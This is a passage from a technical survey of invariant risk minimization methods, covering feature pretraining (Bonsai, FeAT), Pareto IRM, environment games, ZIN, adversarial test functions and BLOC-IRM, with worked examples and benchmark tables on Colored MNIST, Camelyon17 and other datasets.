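3. Train a new network from scratch to minimize the highest average loss in any group.
4. Divide the examples again according to the new network's errors, add these groups to the earlier ones, and repeat step 3 for a chosen number of rounds.
5. Train one final network with a separate linear output for each earlier network, so that each output reproduces that network's predictions.

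The final network must represent all the features that the earlier ones used. IRMv1 or another method then trains a classifier on top, with the features either frozen or still trainable.

Colored MNIST illustrates why the second round finds a new feature. If the first network predicts from color, it is right on every example in one group and wrong on every example in the other. Shape is right 75% of the time in both groups, because the color errors are independent of the digit, so minimizing the worse of the two losses leads to shape. The procedure uses the environment labels only later, when IRMv1 selects between the features.

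On this task, IRMv1 was only one point more accurate with frozen Bonsai features than with ERM pretraining, and it was less accurate than with ERM pretraining when training could still change the Bonsai features. The advantage over ERM pretraining was much larger for some other methods. One of them, which penalizes differences between the environments' gradients, improved from 50.7% to 70.0%.

The Bonsai algorithm made more difference on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue images from five hospitals. Zhang and colleagues trained on three hospitals, tested on a fourth, and chose the settings using held-out images from the training hospitals. ERM reached 66.6% accuracy, and IRMv1 after ERM pretraining reached 68.6%, with standard deviations of 7 to 10 points between runs. On frozen features from two Bonsai rounds, ERM reached 78.2% and IRMv1 78.0%, with standard deviations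 below 3 points, so the improvement came from the features and not the penalty. A third round lowered both results to about 73%, apparently because it contributed weaker features.

### What the network learns before the penalty

In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) analyze mathematically why pretraining matters. Each input in their model has two patches. One contains the invariant and spurious features of the two-bit problem, and the other contains only Gaussian noise. The network applies convolutional filters to both patches and combines their outputs with fixed weights. They train only the filters, using logistic loss.

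The proof for ERM assumes a large sample, two environments, error rates below ½ and a spurious feature that is more reliable on average. It also replaces the network's activation function with the identity, which makes the network linear. Under these assumptions, ERM learns both features, but learns the spurious one faster at every step. This helps explain why an ERM network can fail under reversed colors even though it contains useful information about shape.

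Their theorem on IRMv1 concerns training from small random weights with a large λ. Under further conditions on the network's width, the noise and the initial weights, the penalty becomes arbitrarily small while the network learns almost nothing about either feature, as in the regression example. Adding more environments does not prevent this failure.

They prove, again for a linear network, that the next IRMv1 step after ERM has converged strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the spurious one. We can check this with the probabilities of Colored MNIST. Let the log-odds be a·shape + b·color, with each feature equal to 1 or −1. ERM converges to a = 1.10 and b = 1.73. From that point, a gradient descent step on the penalty lowers b and raises a by about half as much.

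Another result is that if pretraining has hardly learned the invariant feature, the next step weakens it further. With the same probabilities, this happens at a = 0 and b = 1.2 if λ exceeds about 12. But at a = 0 and b = 1.73, where a model that uses only color would converge, both the risk and the penalty increase the shape weight. The result therefore applies better to pretraining that stops early than to every network that has missed a feature. All these pretraining results also concern a single step, so they don't show where further training would end.

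Chen and colleagues also propose Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), an alternative to Bonsai that keeps one set of features throughout and adds a new classifier in each round. The objective combines the highest loss on the groups that earlier rounds got wrong with a term that preserves performance on the groups they got right. The table gives IRMv1's test accuracy on Colored MNIST from different starting points.

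| Starting point | Zhang and colleagues, original task (%) | Chen and colleagues, original task (%) | Chen and colleagues, 10% label noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 54.0 | – | – |
| ERM, features trainable | 68.9 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| ERM, features frozen | – | 59.8 | 73.8 |
| Bonsai, features trainable | 66.5 | – | – |
| Bonsai, features frozen | 69.9 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| FeAT, features frozen | – | 70.6 | 82.3 |

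The number of rounds also matters for FeAT. On the original task, a second round raised test accuracy from 11.1% to 70.6%, but a third lowered it to 10.1%, evidently because the network was relying on color again. A developer can detect this without test data, because accuracy on the examples the network had classified correctly in earlier rounds fell from 88% to 44%.

Results on Camelyon17 are less favorable to Bonsai. IRMv1 reached 73.6% from Bonsai features, 75.7% from ERM features and 78.0% from FeAT features. Chen and colleagues gave ERM and Bonsai the same number of training steps, which may put Bonsai at a disadvantage, since it trains several networks. The order is also uncertain because the standard deviations are 3 to 7 points.

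### Conflicting gradients

Even with good features, the risk and the penalty pull the weights in different directions. At the ERM solution, the gradient of the risk is zero, so the penalty alone determines the first step. After that step reduces the color weight, the risk gradient pushes the weight back up. Chen and colleagues, in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, compared the directions of the two gradients over the 50 epochs after pretraining and found conflicts for IRMv1 and the other penalties they examined.

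At any minimum of the risk plus λ times the penalty, the gradients of the two terms cancel, so they point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. A conflict between them is therefore not a fault in itself. The practical difficulty is that λ, which sets the trade-off between the two terms, has to be chosen in advance for the whole of training.

Some penalties can reward worse performance. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes the variance penalty in training with two contexts, one with reliable supervision and one with noisy supervision. The variance is then a quarter of the squared difference between their risks. If the objective is the average risk plus β times this variance, and the reliable context's risk is lower by more than 1/β, then raising that lower risk reduces the objective. The paper proposes treating the reliable context's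 risk as a constant when differentiating the penalty, so that training can no longer reduce the penalty by making that context worse.

A weighted sum can also miss some compromises altogether. Consider three predictors:

| Predictor | Risk | Penalty | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1 + 10λ |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 + 6λ |
| C | 10 | 1 | 10 + λ |

None of the three is at least as good as another on both measures, so all three are Pareto optimal. B is the most balanced, but its sum is lower than A's only if λ is above 1.25 and lower than C's only if λ is below 0.8, so no λ makes B's sum the lowest. On a plot of risk against penalty, B lies on a part of the Pareto front that bulges away from the origin, and minimizing a weighted sum can't find such points.

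In the two-bit counterexample, the invariant predictor is not on the Pareto front, because the extra solution also has zero penalty but a lower risk. Chen and colleagues therefore add the variance of the risks as a third objective.

### Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization

Their method, PAIR, replaces the fixed weights with weights that it recalculates at every step.

1. Train with ERM alone, which brings the network close to the Pareto front.
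2. Give each objective a preference value. The target is a Pareto optimal solution at which preference times loss is the same for all objectives.
3. At each later step, compute the gradients of the risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the variance, and find the direction that would bring the three products closer together.
4. Choose weights for which the combined gradient follows this direction as closely as possible while still improving the objective that is furthest from its target.
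5. Update the network with these weights and repeat from step 3.

In most experiments, the preferences were 1 for the risk, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the variance. At a risk of 0.5, the exact target for the IRMv1 penalty would be 5 × 10⁻¹¹. These values in effect prioritize the two penalties, and the developer no longer has to find precise weights. The method can save computation by calculating the weights from the gradients of the last layer only, which worked about as well.

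On Colored MNIST, this version of PAIR reached 69.2% accuracy on the original task and 83.7% with 10% label noise. Both results were about 2 to 3 points better than a fixed weighted sum of the same three objectives, but less than one point better than the variance penalty alone. PAIR's clearer benefit is easier tuning. It performed well across different pretraining lengths, and an extensive search over pretraining lengths and penalty weights for the fixed sum found nothing better than PAIR.

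Chen and colleagues also compared nine methods on six datasets with realistic changes between environments. PAIR had the best average rank, 2.17, compared with 4.00 for the fixed sum, 4.50 for ERM and 7.67 for IRMv1. ERM did better than PAIR on two of the six datasets. The researchers suspect that minibatches bias the calculated direction and that noisy estimates of the IRMv1 penalty limit the gains on some datasets.

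They apply the same idea when choosing among trained models, considering the penalty as well as validation accuracy. For IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, this raised accuracy with reversed colors from 9.9% to 24.2%, which is still well below random guessing.

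## Solving the exact problem as a game between environments

IRMv1 needs a penalty weight, and even a penalty of zero establishes only scalar invariance. Ahuja, Shanmugam, Varshney and Dhurandhar did away with the penalty in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* by giving every training environment its own classifier. The model applies all the classifiers to a shared representation Φ and predicts with their average. With n environments, this is

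w_av = (w¹ + … + wⁿ)/n

The players in the game are the environments. Each one adjusts only its own classifier wᵉ to reduce its own risk, Rᵉ(w_av∘Φ). The classifiers form a Nash equilibrium when no environment can lower its risk by changing its own classifier while the others keep theirs fixed. The full problem is to find the Φ with the lowest summed risk among those that have an equilibrium.

The classifiers in the game can be nonlinear, whereas IRMv1 only tests a scalar classifier. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) gives this as the reason the game is closer to the original objective.

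### Why equilibria are invariant predictors

The main theorem is that the averages found at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors if the class of permitted classifiers is closed under addition and multiplication by constants.

Suppose first that the average is not optimal in environment e, so some permitted classifier w′ has a lower risk there. Environment e can then switch to

n·w′ − (the sum of the other classifiers)

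This makes the average equal to w′, which lowers the risk in e. The closure condition guarantees that the new classifier is permitted, so the original choices were not an equilibrium.

For the other direction, suppose w is optimal on Φ in every environment, and let every environment choose w. If one environment deviates, the average is still a permitted classifier, so its risk in that environment cannot be lower than that of w. The choices are therefore an equilibrium.

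In the three-variable regression, the best coefficient on X₁ is 1 in both environments, so any two coefficients that average 1 are an equilibrium. They could be 5 and −3, for example, and Zhang and colleagues consider this lack of agreement a limitation when one wants a single invariant classifier. On X₂ alone, the best average coefficient is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other, so no equilibrium exists and the game correctly rejects X₂.

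Linear functions and standard kernel methods meet the closure condition. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because the sum of two networks with 390 hidden units per layer can require 780 per layer. The paper extends the theorem to ReLU networks of unlimited depth, which can approximate the required classifiers arbitrarily well.

### What bounds on the classifiers change

Linear classifiers with bounded weights also violate the condition, because multiplying the weights by a large enough constant puts them outside the bounds. The paper proves that every Φ has an equilibrium if the set of allowed weights is closed, bounded and convex and the loss is convex. But the average classifier is guaranteed to be invariant only if every environment's weights lie strictly inside the bounds.

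Because an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist, the equilibrium constraint cannot rule out any representation. Suppose Φ passes on both X₁ and X₂, and every coefficient must lie between −2 and 2. The environment with s = 20 has the higher best coefficient on X₂, so it raises its own coefficient to the limit of 2. The environment with s = 10 can still offset this by choosing −0.18. The average is then 0.091 on X₁ and 0.909 on X₂, which is the least-squares solution for s = 10.

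This equilibrium relies almost entirely on the spurious input. Its summed risk is 1.90, compared with 30 for X₁, so the search over Φ would choose it over X₁. Without bounds, the same representation has no equilibrium.

### Training by taking turns

The training method is called best-response dynamics. In its pure form, each player in turn makes the best possible choice given the current choices of the others. For neural networks, a gradient step replaces the exact best choice:

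1. Start with one classifier per environment and a representation Φ.
2. In the version with a learned representation (V-IRM), take a gradient step on Φ to reduce the summed risk of the current average. In the version with a fixed representation (F-IRM), leave Φ as the identity, so that the classifiers receive the raw input.
3. For each environment in turn, take a gradient step on its classifier to reduce the risk of the average on that environment's data.
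4. Repeat from step 2 until a stopping rule applies.

The step on Φ is an ordinary ERM step with the classifiers held fixed. It does not account for how each environment's classifier would change given the new features, so it does not directly favor representations that have an equilibrium. The paper also notes that no known method is guaranteed to find an equilibrium in games of this kind.

*FL Games* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to data that stay on separate devices or in separate hospitals. It lists not needing a penalty weight as an advantage, but notes that updating the players in turn makes training time grow in proportion to the number of environments, so its version lets all the players update at once. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) applies the game to language models, with one output layer per environment on top of a shared network. It averages the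 layers' predictions and updates the layers in turn.

The case for F-IRM depends on a second theorem, which shows that fixing Φ to the identity loses no invariant predictors. Among other conditions, the theorem requires every candidate representation to be one-to-one. But a one-to-one representation discards no information, so it is invariant only if the best prediction from the complete input is the same in every environment. In that case, ERM has the same exact solution. The theorem therefore does not cover the problems where IRM is most useful.

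On Colored MNIST, the game has no equilibrium when the classifiers are unrestricted and Φ is the identity. This is because, when shape and color agree, they indicate the correct label in 96.4% of cases in one training environment and 92.3% in the other.

### Oscillation and the stopping rule

Without an equilibrium, the players' choices never converge. In the three-variable regression with both inputs and no bounds, exact best responses move the average coefficient on X₂ back and forth between 0.909 and 0.952. In each cycle, the s = 20 environment raises its own coefficient by 0.087 and the s = 10 environment lowers its own by the same amount, so the two coefficients move apart without limit.

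*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* reports a similar pattern in neural networks. On a clothing version of Colored MNIST, the training accuracy of the average of the two classifiers first rose, then swung between about 88% and 75%. The average's output was strongly correlated with color when accuracy was high and barely correlated with it when accuracy was low. The two classifiers had developed color weights of opposite sign. When the average follows color, most of its errors are on images whose color is misleading. These images are more common in one environment, so that environment's classifier shifts against color. On the next turn, the other environment's classifier can improve more by using color, so it shifts the average back.

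This explains the alternation but not the low points. If each environment in Colored MNIST played its exact best response, the color weight would alternate between 1.39 and 2.20 in log-odds, while the shape weight stayed at 1.10. The color weight would always be larger, so color would decide every prediction, and accuracy with reversed colors would be 10%. The phases in which the model hardly uses color must come from details of training, such as gradient steps that overshoot once the opposing weights have grown large.

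The stopping rule is meant to end training in one of these phases. Training runs for at least one pass through the data, then stops as soon as training accuracy falls below a threshold, which the researchers chose by looking at a plot of training accuracy. The rule needs no test data, but it depends on the less accurate state being the one that ignores the spurious feature, which the researchers knew because they had designed the task. If shape were the more reliable cue, a fall in training accuracy would not show that the model had stopped using color. The threshold also partly replaces the penalty weight as a value to tune.

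Gupta and colleagues reduce the oscillation by having each player respond to the average of its opponents' past choices. A later version of *FL Games* (2022) says the aim is to make good stopping points easier to find, not to eliminate the oscillation.

### Results on Colored MNIST

The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs. The researchers ran all the methods themselves, including IRMv1.

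| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 ± 0.2 | 10.5 ± 0.7 |
| Worst-environment training | 84.3 ± 0.4 | 15.2 ± 2.5 |
| Game, fixed representation | 63.4 ± 1.1 | 59.9 ± 2.7 |
| Game, learned representation | 64.0 ± 1.0 | 49.1 ± 3.4 |
| IRMv1 | 59.3 ± 4.4 | 62.8 ± 9.6 |
| ERM on uncolored images | 71.8 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 0.7 |

Both versions of the game use color far less than ERM does. The fixed version does about as well as IRMv1, since the three-point difference is well within the noise. The learned version does no better than guessing at test, and its accuracy drops by 15 points from training to test, so it still uses color. Both versions also recognize the digits poorly. With uninformative colors, the fixed version should score about 62% and the learned one about 57%, compared with 75% for a perfect shape rule.

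The paper's claim that low variance is a strength of the game depends on an unusually erratic IRMv1 baseline. Arjovsky and colleagues had reported 66.9 ± 2.5 for IRMv1, a spread similar to the fixed game's. They trained on all the images at every step, while the comparison here used minibatches of 256, which may explain part of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues later compared the two methods over their wider range of test environments. When training used all the images at once, the game averaged 65.7% and IRMv1 averaged 67.1%. With small minibatches, the game averaged 67.7% and IRMv1 averaged 68.3%.

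The game did best on the clothing task, where the learned version reached 70.2 ± 1.5%, against 55.3 ± 12.4% for IRMv1 and 22.5 ± 0.7% for ERM. On a task with colored circles and squares, it scored 50.0 ± 0.2%, which is what a model gets by always giving the same answer. ERM reached 67% on uncolored shapes.

### Linear regression games

*Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) studies a case simple enough for a convergence proof. Two environments each choose a linear predictor on the raw inputs, and the model is the sum of the two predictors. Without bounds on the coefficients, an equilibrium exists only if both environments have the same least-squares solution. The paper therefore limits every coefficient to between −W and W, which guarantees an equilibrium.

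They can describe this equilibrium exactly if the inputs have mean zero, both least-squares solutions lie within the bounds, and any input whose best coefficient differs between environments is uncorrelated with all the other inputs. For each such input, the equilibrium coefficient is the best value closer to zero if the two best values have the same sign, and zero if they have opposite signs. The table compares this with ERM when the input has the same variance in both environments and the environments have equal amounts of data.

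| Best coefficient in A | Best coefficient in B | Bounded game | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.15 |

In the second row, with W = 2, B raises its coefficient by 0.3 each turn until it reaches 2. A responds with −1.5, the sum is 0.5, and neither can improve. In the third row, A would need −2.5 to reach its best value but has to stop at −2, so the two coefficients cancel.

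The convergence theorem states that alternating exact least-squares fits reach this equilibrium under the same conditions. The number of turns needed is roughly 2W divided by the smallest difference between the environments' best coefficients. The fits can converge to a result that is not invariant, as in the second row.

The game can also improve on ERM when a hidden variable influences both the label and the spurious inputs. If the hidden variable's influence keeps those inputs uncorrelated, the game ends closer to the causal coefficients than ERM does, except for special proportions of data from the two environments. The game recovers the causal coefficients exactly if every spurious coefficient changes sign between the environments. These results need only two environments, whereas the linear theorem for IRM needs more as the number of inputs grows.

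This guarantee does not cover spurious inputs that are effects of the label, such as X₂ in the three-variable regression. In that regression, the bounded game's solution is only slightly closer to X₁ than ERM's, with a coefficient of 0.909 on X₂ instead of 0.938.

More environments can make the result worse. With an odd number of environments, the game's solution is the median of their best coefficients. Adding a third environment with a best coefficient of 0.7 to the last row of the table changes the solution from 0 to 0.7, while ERM gives 0.33. The game has no advantage over ERM in this example, although Ahuja and colleagues expect the advantage to extend to more than two environments.

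They also tested the bounded game on regressions in which the spurious inputs are effects of the label. In a problem with two inputs and correct coefficients of 1 and 0, the game gave 0.95 and 0.05, compared with 0.63 and 0.44 for IRMv1 and 0.34 and 0.67 for ERM. The label noise had a standard deviation of only 0.2 in one environment and 2 in the other, so the first environment's own least-squares solution is already about 0.96 and 0.04. The game worked here because it selected that solution, which it could not do in the three-variable regression because the label is noisy in both environments.

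The next table gives squared distances from the correct coefficients in problems with ten inputs and no hidden variables. A predictor that always outputs zero would score 5.

| Method | Label noise varies, 100 examples | Label noise varies, 1,000 examples | Effect noise varies, 100 examples | Effect noise varies, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded game | 4.22 ± 0.55 | 0.03 ± 0.003 | 7.98 ± 0.59 | 0.43 ± 0.02 |
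| IRMv1 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.04 ± 0.06 | 0.96 ± 0.17 | 0.51 ± 0.11 |
| ERM | 4.35 ± 0.12 | 4.51 ± 0.07 | 1.16 ± 0.06 | 1.12 ± 0.03 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 7.91 ± 0.46 | 5.00 ± 0.00 | 3.46 ± 0.37 | 0.002 ± 0.0003 |

With 1,000 examples, the game does far better than IRMv1 when the label noise varies and about as well when the noise in the effects varies. With 100 examples, it does worse than IRMv1 in both cases, and much worse than ERM when the noise in the effects varies. Training lasted for a fixed number of passes through the data, so smaller datasets meant fewer updates. Some of these errors may therefore come from stopping before the coefficients had reached their bounds.

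## Other ways to solve the exact problem

Like the game, several other methods train a separate classifier for each environment. Some compare a shared classifier against these, some differentiate through the steps that train them, and some force them to agree.

| Approach | What it computes | Main cost | Classifiers it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | How much loss each environment could save with its own classifier | Extra classifiers that compete with the representation during training | Any class the developer can train well |
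| Differentiation through training | How the representation affects the result of a few training steps | Second derivatives, and memory for every step | Those that a few steps can reach |
| Consensus | One averaged classifier and its gradient in each environment | One classifier per environment, plus a penalty weight | Small changes to the classifier's weights |

None of these has replaced IRMv1. In 2026, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* still describes the exact problem as intractable and IRMv1 as the relaxation researchers typically use.

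### Comparing a shared classifier with environment-specific ones

*Invariant Rationalization* (2020) trains three networks. A generator masks part of each input, for example some words of a text, and passes on the rest, Z. One predictor receives only Z, and a second receives Z and the environment label E. If both predictors are flexible enough, their lowest cross-entropy losses are the conditional entropies H(Y|Z) and H(Y|Z, E). These are equal exactly when the environment gives no information about the target label Y beyond what Z gives. The generator is therefore trained to make both the first predictor's loss and the gap between the two losses small.

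Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, write the same comparison for a general representation Φ, with a shared classifier w and one classifier wᵉ per environment:

minimize over Φ and w, maximize over all wᵉ: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ·Σₑ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) − Rᵉ(wᵉ∘Φ)]

Maximizing over wᵉ means training it to minimize its own risk. The second sum is then the total amount by which risk would fall if each environment used its own best classifier instead of the shared one.

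For squared error, the best unrestricted wᵉ outputs the average label mᵉ(h) among cases with Φ(X) = h, as derived earlier. The gap in environment e is then

Eᵉ[(w(Φ(X)) − mᵉ(Φ(X)))²]

This is zero only if w equals mᵉ at every value that occurs. If the gap is zero in every environment, w is optimal in all of them, which is exact invariance. The conclusion holds only if wᵉ can represent mᵉ. If wᵉ could only rescale the model's output, a zero gap would establish only scalar invariance.

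The environment-specific losses do not depend on w, so for a given Φ the best w is the one that ordinary training on the pooled data would find. Therefore, only Φ can remove a spurious feature. The penalty is the same excess risk that IRMv2 computes by formula, but estimating it with trained classifiers also works for other losses and nonlinear functions. As with IRMv2, gradually shrinking a feature does not reduce the penalty. A generator that masks features avoids this problem because it either keeps or removes each feature entirely.

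In Colored MNIST, the gap is zero for shape and 0.0085 per example for shape and color together. Keeping only the shape gives the lower objective once λ exceeds about 24, compared with about 62 for IRMv1. But a gap of 0.0085 is easy to miss if the classifiers are poorly trained. Lin and colleagues prove that their objective selects the invariant features if, among other conditions, every fitted classifier comes within ε of its lowest possible loss and λ lies between two limits. With the probabilities of Colored MNIST, their formulas leave room for a suitable λ only if ε is below about 0.0002. (This is sufficient, not necessary.)

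Overfitting causes the opposite error. If an environment-specific classifier memorizes the flipped labels in its own data, the gap is large for shape too, so the comparison is more reliable on held-out examples.

*Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains* (2020) compares, in each environment, a classifier trained there with one trained on all the other environments. A layer that reverses gradients, as in domain-adversarial training, lets the representation and the environment's own classifier train toward opposite goals. In the three-variable regression with only X₂, the gap between the two classifiers totals 0.033, compared with 0.0075 when the second classifier is fitted to the pooled data. The signal is stronger because the pooled classifier is already a compromise between the environments.

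### When nobody has labeled the environments

The same objective can help find environments, but not from inputs and labels alone. Lin and colleagues show this with two pairs of environments. In the first pair, shape indicates the label correctly 75% of the time in both environments, while color does so 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second pair, color is correct 85% of the time in both environments, while shape is correct 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Mixing the environments in each pair equally gives the same joint distribution, so no algorithm can tell from the mixture which feature is invariant.

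They built an image dataset for each account. IRM with the true environment labels reached 66.4% test accuracy on the first dataset and 84.7% on the second. A method that infers environments from an ERM model's errors reached 67.2% and 17.8%. It apparently succeeded on the first dataset only because ERM relied mainly on color there.

ZIN therefore asks for extra information about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph, and trains a network to sort the examples into the environments with the largest gap. The extra information must not help predict the label once the invariant features are known. Otherwise the network can find a split in which even the invariant features look unstable. On the house price data, with the year of construction as the extra information, ZIN had a mean squared error of 0.334, against 0.446 for IRM with hand-made environments and 0.476 for ERM. But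 the experiments used a first-order approximation of the gap, so they do not test the full comparison.

### Adversarial test functions

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, do not train a complete classifier for each environment. They train a test function fᵉ that tries to predict the errors of the shared predictor g. Their penalty is the largest value that the test functions can give to

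Σₑ Eᵉ[(Y − g(X))·fᵉ(X) − ½·fᵉ(X)²]

Let m be the average label in environment e given the variables that g uses. For fixed values of those variables, the expression averages to (m − g)f − ½f². The best test function is f = m − g, the correction that would make g equal m, and it gives a value of ½(m − g)². The penalty is therefore half the gap from the previous method. A zero penalty again means exact invariance if the class of test functions contains every such correction. For neural networks, Gu and colleagues give the test functions two more layers than g and twice its width.

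A test function may use only the variables that g uses. Without this restriction, the penalty would measure the distance from the best prediction given all the inputs, and minimizing it would amount to ordinary regression. In the three-variable regression, the predictor X₁ would then have a penalty of 14, compared with 0.007 for the pooled predictor. With the restriction, X₁ has a penalty of zero.

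The developer can also allow a larger class of test functions than of predictors. If g is linear but the test functions may include squares of the inputs, a predictor passes only if its errors are also uncorrelated with those squares. When the true relation is known to be linear, this can sometimes identify it from a single environment. It would not help in the three-variable regression, because all the relations there are linear, including the spurious ones.

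The restriction makes training harder because the permitted test functions change whenever g adds or drops a variable. Gu and colleagues attach a gate to each variable and train the probability that the gate is open. They replace the random on-off choice with a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through, and gradually make the approximation sharper. In the linear experiments, they update the test functions three times after each update of the predictor and the gates.

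They tested the linear version on random causal systems with 70 inputs and two environments. The label had at least five causes and five direct effects among the inputs, and its noise level differed between environments. The squared distance between the pooled least-squares coefficients and the true ones stayed at about 1.5 regardless of sample size. The new method reduced it to about 0.01 with 1,000 examples per environment. But training was unstable, and the method needed 5,000 examples and a final refit on the selected variables to match a regression on the true causes.

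A second test used measurements from a physical tunnel containing a controllable light source, two rotating polarizers and several sensors. The task was to find which of 11 variables directly affect one infrared reading. The neural version found all five causes, but the linear version missed the two polarizer angles, whose effect follows a squared cosine. When the researchers strongly disturbed the one misleading sensor, the share of variance explained by an ordinary network fell by 0.2, while the refitted neural version performed almost the same as a network given the true causes.

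The third test was closer to the usual setting of IRM. Gu and colleagues classified waterbirds and landbirds using 500 features from a pretrained network. The background matched the bird in most training images but almost never in test images. Their method performed close to a linear model trained on data without this correlation. IRM and worst-group training did worse than a linear model trained only on the environment with the weaker correlation.

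Gu and colleagues suggest a penalty weight of about 36 for finding causes and report that the exact value matters little with enough data. Whether this advice holds depends on how much the environments differ. In the three-variable regression, with half the squared error as the loss, X₁ has the lowest objective only when the weight is above about 3,750.

The larger limitation is that the method selects from given variables, whereas IRM constructs features. Gu and colleagues say the approach could extend to learned representations, but two environments would no longer be enough. Even a linear representation that outputs r features needs at least r environments, and they conjecture that no finite number is enough for an unrestricted representation.

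### Differentiating through training steps

Instead of training an environment's classifier to completion, a method can take a few training steps and calculate how the result depends on the starting point. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) adapts a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains a model so that a few gradient steps prepare it for a new task. The inner update adapts the parameters θ to environment i:

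θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Rⁱ(θ)

The outer update then changes the original parameters to reduce the adapted model's risk in another environment j. By the chain rule, its gradient is

(I − α∇²Rⁱ(θ))·∇Rʲ(θᵢ′)

The bracket contains second derivatives, which account for how θ affects the inner step. Each further inner step adds another bracket and another set of intermediate results to store. A first-order version omits the brackets, which saves computation but gave worse results.

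Stopping after a few steps introduces an approximation error. For a linear classifier with squared error, K steps multiply the difference from the best classifier by (I − 2αM)ᴷ, where M is the second-moment matrix of the features. The error shrinks quickly for large-scale features and slowly for small ones. In the earlier example with X₂ scaled down to 0.01·X₂, M has eigenvalues of about 10 and 0.0011. With α = 0.05, one step removes almost all the error in the first direction, but halving the error in the second takes about 6,300 steps. One or two steps would therefore barely move the classifier toward using X₂, even when the best classifier uses it.

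More inner steps would not make the method equivalent to IRM, because a classifier trained in one environment can have low risk in another even when the representation is not invariant. Suppose the inner steps fully train the classifier and nothing else. With both inputs of the regression, the classifier from s = 10 has a risk of 0.99 at s = 20, and the classifier from s = 20 has a risk of 0.93 at s = 10. With X₁ alone, the risks are 20 at s = 20 and 10 at s = 10. The transferred classifiers that use both inputs are slightly suboptimal in the new environment, but their total risk is still far lower than that of the invariant classifier.

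The paper adds an auxiliary loss, the standard deviation of the outer risks, to encourage the adapted models to perform equally well. This helps in Colored MNIST because the outer risks are equal for shape but differ for shape and color together, so the method selects shape if the auxiliary loss has a weight of more than about 5. The invariance therefore comes mostly from the auxiliary loss. In the regression, however, the auxiliary loss favors the spurious input, as the variance penalty does.

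### Making the classifiers agree

Zhang and colleagues, who tested IRM methods over 19 color settings, replace the game's separate classifiers with a single one. Their method, BLOC-IRM, works as follows:

1. Start every environment's classifier from the same weights and train it on that environment's data.
2. Replace all the classifiers with their average, w*.
3. Update the representation to reduce Σₑ [Rᵉ(w*∘Φ) + γ·‖∇Rᵉ(w*∘Φ)‖²], where the gradient is with respect to all the weights of w*.
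4. Repeat from step 1.

Averaging alone does not enforce invariance, because any set of weight vectors has an average. With both inputs of the regression, the average of the two best classifiers puts a weight of 0.069 on X₁ and 0.931 on X₂, and its summed risk is 1.88, compared with 30 for using X₁ alone. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the averaged classifier was also not close to optimal in the individual environments when they left out the penalty in step 3. They therefore added the penalty with a weight of one million, so the method still has the tuning problem of IRMv1.

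In the BLOC-IRM experiments, step 1 is a single gradient step. Under plain gradient descent, taking one step per environment from the same weights and averaging the results is identical to taking one step on the average risk. With Adam, which was used on Colored MNIST, the two differ somewhat because each classifier has its own optimizer. BLOC-IRM as tested is therefore close to a simpler procedure that trains the classifier by ERM and uses the penalty only when training the representation.

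The penalty covers every weight of the classifier, while IRMv1's covers only its overall scale. It still detects only whether a small change to those weights would reduce the loss. For a linear final layer with squared or logistic loss, that is enough to establish optimality among linear classifiers, but not exact invariance.

The next table gives average accuracy and, in brackets, the gap between the best and worst test environments, both in percentage points. The fourth column shows the highest average among the seven earlier IRM methods in the comparison.

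| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | Best earlier method | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 49.2 (90.7) | 68.3 (2.0) | 68.8 | 69.5 (1.0) |
| Colored clothing | 49.8 (88.6) | 68.8 (1.5) | 69.1 | 69.4 (1.1) |
| Colored objects | 41.1 (86.4) | 64.4 (4.2) | 65.1 | 66.0 (4.1) |
| Photographs paired with digits | 40.4 (85.5) | 61.5 (7.2) | 63.0 | 63.7 (4.9) |
| Smiling faces (CelebA) | 72.4 (10.7) | 72.5 (10.2) | 72.9 | 73.4 (8.8) |
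| Four photo collections (VLCS) | 63.2 (12.4) | 62.7 (12.7) | 63.4 | 63.6 (11.6) |
| Photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 70.0 (14.3) | 68.9 (15.0) | 70.2 | 70.3 (14.7) |

BLOC-IRM has the highest average on every dataset, but its lead over the best earlier method is always below one point. On the last two datasets, the lead is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. These are also the only datasets without a deliberately constructed spurious correlation, and ERM beats IRMv1 on both. Three of their four test environments were also training environments (with new images), so the averages mostly measure performance in familiar conditions.

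The choice of penalty matters more than these differences between methods. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the full gradient penalty with IRMv1's scalar one, average accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 69.5% to 67.1%. Replacing it with the variance of the risks lowered accuracy to 62.7%.

They also tried the version of Colored MNIST with 10% label noise, where IRMv1 loses its advantage. BLOC-IRM averaged 84.2% accuracy with a gap of 11.0 points between environments, ERM 83.1% with a gap of 13.8, and IRMv1 76.9% with a gap of 27.7. A perfect classifier based only on shape would score 90% with no gap, so BLOC-IRM still relied on color.

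### Batch size and other training conditions

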